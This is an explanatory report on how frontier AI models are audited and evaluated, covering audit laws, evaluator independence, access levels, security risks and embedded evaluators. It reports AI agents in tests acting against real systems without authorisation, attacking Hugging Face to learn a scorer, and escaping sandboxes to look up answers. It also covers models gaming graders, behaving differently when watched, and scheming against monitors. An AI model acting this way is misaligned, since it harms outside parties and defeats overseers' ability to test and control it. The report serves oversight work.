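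The law could in principle cover a large foreign developer. The state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but a developer with no office, customers or assets in the United States could ignore both the auditor and the fine.

A federal law could also require outside audits, but it could interfere with state requirements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require third-party audits of developers above the same $500 million threshold by designated "independent verification organizations". The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment. An audit of safety practices covers much of that work, so the Illinois requirement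 might be partly or wholly overridden. Mintz noted in July that the sponsors had not yet formally introduced the bill.

In a document unveiled at the White House in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. All six companies are American, and the pledge is voluntary.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection offers little to the developer of a free foreign model, who has few American lawsuits to fear. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol in a public state registry, through which people could report misconduct. This duty would apply to auditors whatever the developer's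 nationality. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and either has lapsed if the legislature did not pass it before the two-year session closed on 31 August 2026.

### Who supervises the evaluators

Legally requiring developers to hire an auditor does little if they can choose a lenient one. After Enron, the US Congress responded to this problem in accounting by creating a public board that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Several proposals would create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

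For now, evaluators mostly supervise themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at the evaluator Transluce. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science and finds large gaps.

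The checklist's question on employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while evaluating the model. It leaves out a job that ended last month, past consulting and a pending offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months. In an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could accurately answer "No" to the question on simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. Under the standard, however, the talks were not a reason to keep that person off the work.

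Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but only requires disclosure when a competitor owns shares in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor the following year. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. American heart associations are stricter in the equivalent case when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

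Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but his examples don't support that. They establish conflicts of interest, and none shows that an evaluator changed a finding. Still, the Forum could close most of these gaps by asking a few more questions and adding a look-back period, and it's hard to see a good reason not to.

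No checklist can remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access while the developer decides whom to invite.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, choose the auditor for each audit. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave the audits to private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

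Neutral assignment is the strongest part of the plan because auditors would get their next job from the clearinghouse and so have much less to fear from an angry developer. But if partisan influence over agencies is growing, a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would be exposed to it too. The fees are also optional, so a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. A foreign developer has even less reason to join unless American buyers start asking for the clearinghouse's reports.

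European proposals put more weight on accreditation. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run a scheme that checks evaluators' competence, independence and integrity, partly so that developers will trust them with confidential information. In Britain, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the government's technology department, lists quality and skills among the main problems in the market for outside AI checks. An accreditor could start checking ownership, funding and security right away, since other industries already have rules for them. Checking competence will take longer. There is so little agreement on evaluation methods that an accreditor might certify only that an evaluator follows its own procedures carefully.

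A badly designed assessment scheme could leave the public worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that assessments could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

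SB 813 shows how a certification scheme could end up protecting companies. Developers would have wanted certificates for the legal protection they carried, and certifying bodies would have needed developers as customers. If the state had supervised those bodies poorly, the most lenient one could have won the most business, and a person harmed by a certified model would have found it harder to sue.

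## Giving evaluators enough access, and keeping the tests secure

Even a skilled, independent evaluator can judge only what it can examine. Model A's developer decides how much access its evaluator gets, while Model B's evaluator can download the weights but has nobody to ask about them.

### What each kind of access can establish

An evaluator with public access uses the same service as any customer, so it can find out how the finished product behaves but not what the safeguards hide. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics. Public access also begins on release day, too late for the findings to influence the release.

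Testing a version without safeguards helps evaluators tell whether a model is unable to do a dangerous task or is refusing to do it. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, and switch off the separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. If this version fails at the task after the evaluator has made a serious effort to get it to succeed, the model probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, so the evaluator has to test those too.

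Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces help evaluators tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. But a trace can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so a trace that shows no sign of holding back is only weak evidence that the model didn't.

Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own examples to see which hidden abilities emerge. This gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, and it matters most when customers can also fine-tune the model.

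Some developers have also shown outsiders log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability directly by adding up the values for its tokens. This works only if the evaluator already has the answer's wording in mind.

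An evaluator with access to the weights can study and alter the model's internal activity, which sometimes uncovers behaviour that no prompt has triggered. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are easier to find this way and very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data.

Nobody can read the training data directly from a model's weights, but researchers have made models reproduce fragments of their training text. A reproduced passage is good evidence that the text was in the data. If the model reproduces nothing, the evaluator learns very little. Evaluators need the training records to establish whether the developer filtered out dangerous material, or whether the test questions were in the data and inflated the scores.

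The developer's staff can explain how they set up the model and what their own tests found. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation like this takes the developer little effort and exposes no secrets, but the reader has to trust the developer.

The table applies this to the ministry's two models.

| Kind of access | Model A (closed, cooperative developer) | Model B (open-weight, developer does not reply) | Questions left open |
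|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Yes | Yes, on the evaluator's own machines | A: what the safeguards hide. B: how other companies have set up their copies |
| Version without safeguards | Yes, for two weeks | The evaluator removes the refusals itself | A: what a longer test would bring out. B: what a better-funded attacker could bring out |
| Reasoning traces | Only if the developer shows them | Yes, if the model writes them | Both: whether the traces are faithful |
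| Fine-tuning | Only if the developer agrees | Yes | A: which hidden abilities further training could bring out |
| Weights | No | Yes | A: whether the model has hidden behaviour that no test prompt set off. B: the same question, with better tools for answering it |
| Training records | Engineers' answers, but no records | Only what the developer has published | Both: whether the data contained dangerous material or the test questions |
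| Staff | Yes | No | B: whether the developer's own tests found the same flaws |

Model B's evaluator may not have this access to later versions. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the model was at first available only as a service. In November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. A draft Chinese export rule could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. If Model B's next version is a closed service, the ministry will lose the advantages of holding the weights and still have nobody to question.

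### Three access levels and the EU code

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define this concretely. It does describe three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each, drawing on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on open-weight models and discussions with experts. They separately consider access to the model, information about it, and time.

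Access Level 1 (AL1) is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of best practice and the least they think a signatory should provide. The evaluator can query the model before release, including a helpful-only variant and versions from different points in training. It can also read the reasoning traces and turn the classifiers on and off. The developer supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), outlines which sensitive topics were in the training data and describes how the safeguards work. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days. They consider AL1 enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

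Parts of this level are inferences from the code. For example, the code requires access to the least-protected versions and their reasoning traces for monitoring after release, and Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release because the security risks and costs are similar.

At Access Level 2 (AL2), the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, change how it selects tokens, and see log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses. The developer also provides a detailed description of its own testing methods. AL2 is meant for a model much more capable than its predecessors. Charnock and colleagues call it state of the art because companies have already provided each of the main forms of model access, but their examples come from different companies and years. They do not identify an evaluator that received everything AL2 includes.

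Access Level 3 (AL3) corresponds to "more innovative" methods. The evaluator gets full access to the model's internal activity, can fine-tune the model with its own training objective and can test the classifiers separately. It also receives a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports, and has more than 20 business days for the evaluation. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this level of access on a closed model. They suggest it when a model shows a step-change in capability or when the deployment decision depends on the result.

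These interpretations are not the Commission's. Charnock and colleagues accept that others could read the code differently, and that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply with it. They are also inconsistent about time, describing AL1 as too short for an evaluator to design its own tests but giving it the same 20-day minimum as AL2.

Even AL1 requires more time than developers usually give. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluator ends up testing an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. That seems right for access to the model, but time is harder to provide because longer tests can delay a release.

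Neither evaluator's access to the ministry's models fits a single level. Model A's evaluator has much of the model access in AL1 but half as much time. Model B's evaluator has the model access of AL3 but less information than AL1 requires, and Charnock and colleagues warn that one form of access does not generally replace another. A test report should therefore list model access, information and time separately, because a single label such as "AL2 access" could hide a shortage of any of them.

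### The risks that access creates

Developers often give security as the reason for limiting access. The most detailed public attempt to map the security risks of such access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The paper draws on three online workshops held from October to December 2025 and some individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government, civil society and cybersecurity. Participants commented on drafts, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026. Google supported the project.

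The resulting matrix pairs eight kinds of access with eight risks. Hurel and colleagues rate a pair high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if the access contributes only indirectly. Some pairs are unrated. The table below reorganizes the matrix by risk and adds examples of the controls they recommend. "Configuration" covers settings such as the system prompt, and "tools" covers the software and outside connections the model can use.

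| Risk | High | Medium | Low | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Reading internals | Queries; changing internals; computing infrastructure | – | Sealed hardware for the weights; a ban on exporting files; session logs |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Training data | Reading internals; evaluation data | Queries; computing infrastructure | Access limited to the agreed task; review of query patterns |
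| Model manipulation (such as planting a backdoor) | Changing internals | Training data; computing infrastructure | Configuration; evaluation data | None listed |
| Safety bypass | Queries; changing internals | Reading internals; configuration; evaluation data; tools | Training data; computing infrastructure | Isolated fine-tuning; time limits; agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Weaponisation (using the model to do harm) | Changing internals | Queries; reading internals; training data; computing infrastructure | Evaluation data | Vetting; access according to clearance; a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
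| Accidental exposure | Reading internals; training data; evaluation data | Changing internals; configuration; computing infrastructure | Queries | Secure workspaces; staff training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise (stolen logins) | Computing infrastructure | Queries; reading or changing internals; configuration; training data; evaluation data | – | Hardware security keys; a security check of the evaluator before access begins |
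| Access persistence (access that outlasts the test) | Changing internals; tools; computing infrastructure | Queries; configuration | – | Logins that expire automatically; a checklist for ending access |

The ability to change a model's internals has four high risk ratings, more than any other kind of access. But shallow access is risky too, because someone who can only send queries may still find a way past the safeguards or collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. A developer therefore needs login controls and expiry dates for access even in an AL1 test.

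Hurel and colleagues assign controls to each risk without varying them by kind of access. They list none for model manipulation, although they consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning, which they recommend against safety bypass, would also give some protection against manipulation. A developer could also discard the copy that the evaluator modified and deploy only from an unmodified original.

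The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "indicative", and some of the attacks are still theoretical. Many of their examples come from outside evaluation. One of the closest to evaluation is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. The theft of METR's access key in 2026 is a newer example of credential compromise. The matrix is probably most useful as a checklist for negotiating access. There are too few known incidents to estimate how likely each attack is, so the matrix gives a developer little basis for refusing access outright.

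The ministry could use the matrix with Model A, but Hurel and colleagues did not study open-weight models or testing by government regulators. Model B's weights are already public, but its evaluator can still leak its test questions or a method it has found for bringing out dangerous abilities.

### Testing without exposing the model or the questions

In an ordinary test of a closed model, either the developer hands over the model or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's machines. A developer that sees the questions could train the next model on them, which would make the test useless. Privacy-preserving evaluation tries to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

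One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and both approve the program that will run. The enclave can supply cryptographic evidence of which program it is running, and it releases only the agreed results.

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that coordinates these steps between organisations. In 2024 Anthropic and UK AISI tried it with public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and part of a set of biology questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes this as a small-scale test that showed more security work was needed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind later took part in a trial with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5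 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. They used unpublished prompts and never saw the weights, while Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards and best practices. It names no model or deadline and does not commit any developer to take part. Its examples of what the research might help measure are workforce and productivity effects, so tests for dangerous capabilities may not come first.

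Such methods could be especially useful for tests that involve state secrets. A government could run a classified cyber benchmark on an unreleased model without showing the developer the questions or obtaining the model's weights. An evaluator in another country could do the same, though lawyers might still have to decide whether the arrangement complied with export controls.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project with the research group EleutherAI to let outsiders run their own safety tests on private training data without seeing the data. A similar arrangement could answer the ministry's main open question about Model B, but only if the developer agreed to connect its data.

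The account of the Gemini trial comes from the organisation that makes the software. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware protections to keep Google out. Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient on large computations and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review query patterns for signs of theft, but a developer cannot do this if it never sees the queries. The developer and evaluators would instead have to agree on limits beforehand, such as a maximum number of queries and a fixed format for results.

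### When a model under test reaches real systems

Hurel and colleagues focus on people who misuse access or make mistakes, and say little about the risk that a model could misbehave during an evaluation. That risk became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when several organisations disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test.

On 28 July UK AISI found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting real-world harm. Most of the actions belonged to one connected episode, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. But in several cases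 an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, prevented something worse.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had left test environments. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* adds that American models attacked outside institutions' systems in these earlier incidents.

In August the American company Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3 had reached the public internet during a supposedly closed test. The model looked for answers there and did not attack anyone. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, explains that Frontier Security ran the test using the British institute's free, open-source Inspect software. Press reports described the test environment as developed by the institute, which could give the impression that the institute ran the test. Frontier Security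 called the opening a leak in the test environment. The institute called the company's claims inaccurate and said that users are responsible for configuring the software.

Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the episode as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks internal guardrails. But it is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models, since American models had gone further in other tests that summer, although the institute's tests had some of their safeguards switched off. The episode is better evidence of a problem with the test, because a model that can look up the answers may score well without much hacking skill. An evaluator should therefore check whether the model had outside access before publishing a result.

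### Who answers for an accident

The organisation that sets up the test environment should be primarily responsible for what a model does outside it, because it controls the network, the monitoring and the instructions. UK AISI largely accepted this responsibility. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and admitted that it had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. It also had no purpose-built live monitoring and had set up some tasks incorrectly. It is now tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring. By the same reasoning, Frontier Security was responsible for its own configuration, even though somebody else wrote the software. The institute could still help other users by making the safest settings the default.

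The developer also has duties, even when the test runs on someone else's machines. It should tell the evaluator about any similar behaviour in its own tests, agree in writing which safeguards will be off, and be ready to cut off the model at any hour. If it hired the evaluator, it is also responsible for that choice and for the conditions it approved. It should therefore check the test environment before letting its model run there.

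Hurel and colleagues instead make the developer responsible for every technical control, treat nearly everything else as shared, and assign no control to the evaluator alone. This makes sense when the developer hosts the test, but not when the evaluator runs the model on its own network.

With Model B, almost all the responsibility falls on the evaluator. The foreign developer has not agreed to the test, may not have warned anyone about the model's behaviour and cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The evaluator should therefore start with all network connections closed and open only those a task needs.

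The overseer is accountable for any decision to run a dangerous test. Before the ministry commissions one, it should ask what the test could damage, whether a test in a closed environment would provide the same information, and who has the authority to stop it. An overseer that does its own testing, as UK AISI does, also needs somebody else to investigate its accidents. The institute briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It also contacted affected parties and plans an independent review by METR. The review is a sensible step, but METR has received funding from the institute, and a reviewer that hadn't would be more convincing.

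The parties should settle these duties in the contract before the test begins, including who will notify outsiders and how quickly. Hurel and colleagues also suggest liability waivers for good-faith research, so that evaluators are not afraid to look for serious flaws. Such a waiver would not normally stop an outsider from claiming compensation for a damaged system, and a small nonprofit evaluator might be unable to pay. The ministry should therefore either require the evaluator to insure against such accidents or agree to cover the loss itself.

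## Placing evaluators inside the developer

An evaluator who tests a model from outside works with whatever the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic compares the role to an employee's. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to staff. The agreements announced by November vary widely in how closely they match that description.

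### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or evade control, wanted to examine more than the finished model. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Much of the evidence lies in how the developer trained the model and how the model behaves when the developer's staff use it.

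Training can reward the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that as this training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership has said it wants. An evaluator with access to only the finished model might notice this behaviour but could not trace it to the reward that produced it.

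Apollo and OpenAI also found that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects how it behaves. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and an evaluator would want to compare it with records of ordinary use. Such records exist before release because developers use new models internally first. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models shortly before release does not adequately manage the risk, because models can be dangerous before public deployment.

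On 1 October 2026 Apollo Research published *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*. It argues that every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) must make four claims about scheming, and that embedded evaluators need deep, persistent access to verify these claims.

The argument is convincing about where the evidence is, but it does not prove that evaluators need to work on site. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release schedules. However, METR needed the developers' approval to disclose non-public information. Evaluators on site are more likely to find information that the developer did not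 think to share or did not want to.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

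METR's report of 26 August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The judgement about purpose is much less certain than the counts. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Software can count messages reliably, and a person can check a sample, but deciding why hundreds of agents acted together means interpreting what they wrote. Greenblatt conceded that researchers lack good ways to understand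 the aims of AI agents working in groups. More days on site would have helped the three get through more of the material, but probably would not have made the agents' aims easier to interpret.

An investigation of one incident also cannot show how often similar incidents happen at the company. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators who worked at the company all year, with access to its incident records, would be much better able to check that number.

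### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The first step in his plan, according to Clubic, was embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also embed evaluators, and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, which is also its business partner, as an evaluator.

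Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the essay and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which six American companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could keep that pledge by hiring a firm that never enters its offices. The chief executives' pledges of 12 September were also voluntary but more demanding.

The details took longer to agree on. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that Anthropic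 had recently become more open in the negotiations.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's pilot assessors. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker promise.

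### The terms compared

The agreements use some technical terms. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that watches AI agents for misbehaviour.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
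|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | Members of Transluce's team, each approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Question | How large are the risks, and how well does the company handle them? | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run did its own checks miss? A test of its monitors is to follow | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | What is going wrong inside models during training? |
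| Systems opened | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety-case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
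| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff on an approved list; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with anyone else | – | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | – |
| Payment | None | – | None | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
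| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| Disputes | METR can contest redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | – | An OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | – |

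METR has the widest access at Anthropic, but customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are still off limits. Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work with other developers. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the question really justifies it. METR's team works separately even from METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic.

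Anthropic does not offer these terms to every evaluator. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can dispute the redactions publicly. A buyer who reads that an organisation "works with Anthropic as an evaluator" may want to ask which tier it is in.

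One of Transluce's terms seems to defeat much of the purpose of embedding evaluators. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. Evaluators asked to be embedded partly because internal models can cause harm before release, but under this agreement the public would not learn what they find about those models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule executives, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has done so.

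Transluce can also take disputes to this committee, first through executives and then directly. It will publish a list of the access it requested, along with what OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This disclosure puts almost no burden on a cooperative developer, and it would make a pattern of refusals obvious.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. A cooling-off rule could address cases like that of the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic.

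### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's assessment is a good test of the OpenAI terms because so much is known about it. Its six people have four months, or 24 person-months. They have to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

1. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Models do not turn to subversion even when demanding tests try to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using the model.
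4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

If the team divided its time equally, each claim would get six person-months. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that, in one training run, the grader gave full marks to a model that had switched off its own activity log. The engineer's account would be direct evidence against the first claim. If the engineer is not on the approved list, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can listen to an engineer who is on the list, but it can't simply publish what it hears.

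Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. Apollo can use the information in its report if OpenAI provides one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the same fact in the training data and records that OpenAI has let it access. If Apollo finds the faulty grader there, it can publish the finding. OpenAI could still redact confidential evidence, but it cannot demand a redaction just because the finding is unfavourable.

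If the records do not settle the matter, Apollo still cannot publish the engineer's account. It can say that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, the report could state that Apollo could not confirm the first claim because OpenAI would not attest to relevant information. The two sides might well argue over how specific that explanation can be, since a detailed one would reveal most of what the engineer said.

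A reader of that sentence could not tell whether the engineer was right. OpenAI might have declined because the story was false or because it was true and embarrassing. An overseer should treat the claim as unproven either way, which gives OpenAI some reason to attest to harmless facts. But the only consequence of declining is a caveat in a long report, so Apollo should list every refusal separately.

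The third claim is difficult for another reason, which is that it says something never happened. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and found no subversion, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 transcripts contain any (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A million transcripts could still contain almost 1,000 attempts. Apollo can do better by concentrating on transcripts flagged by OpenAI's monitors, but then it depends on the monitors to have caught the right ones. The result also depends on the fourth claim, since nobody can count attempts that the transcripts do not reveal.

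### OpenAI's programme and Altman's pledge

Critics of the OpenAI programme mostly object that it is narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what evaluators are missing. The messages would be useful too, because staff may discuss a problem there well before anyone writes a formal report.

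Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and sets different terms for each assessor. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

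OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop best practices. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

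OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, as Anthropic also wrote in September. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month later without waiting for a standard, so the lack of one does not explain OpenAI's narrower terms. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The programme does not keep Altman's pledge unless OpenAI's other agreements are far more generous than the published descriptions suggest.

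OpenAI has better reasons for caution. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR now has people working at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A small team may also do better with a narrow question than a broad one. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said of Anthropic's agreement that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But Krell proposed adding evaluators, and narrowing the question lets the developer decide which part of the company gets examined.

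Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that gives assessors broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

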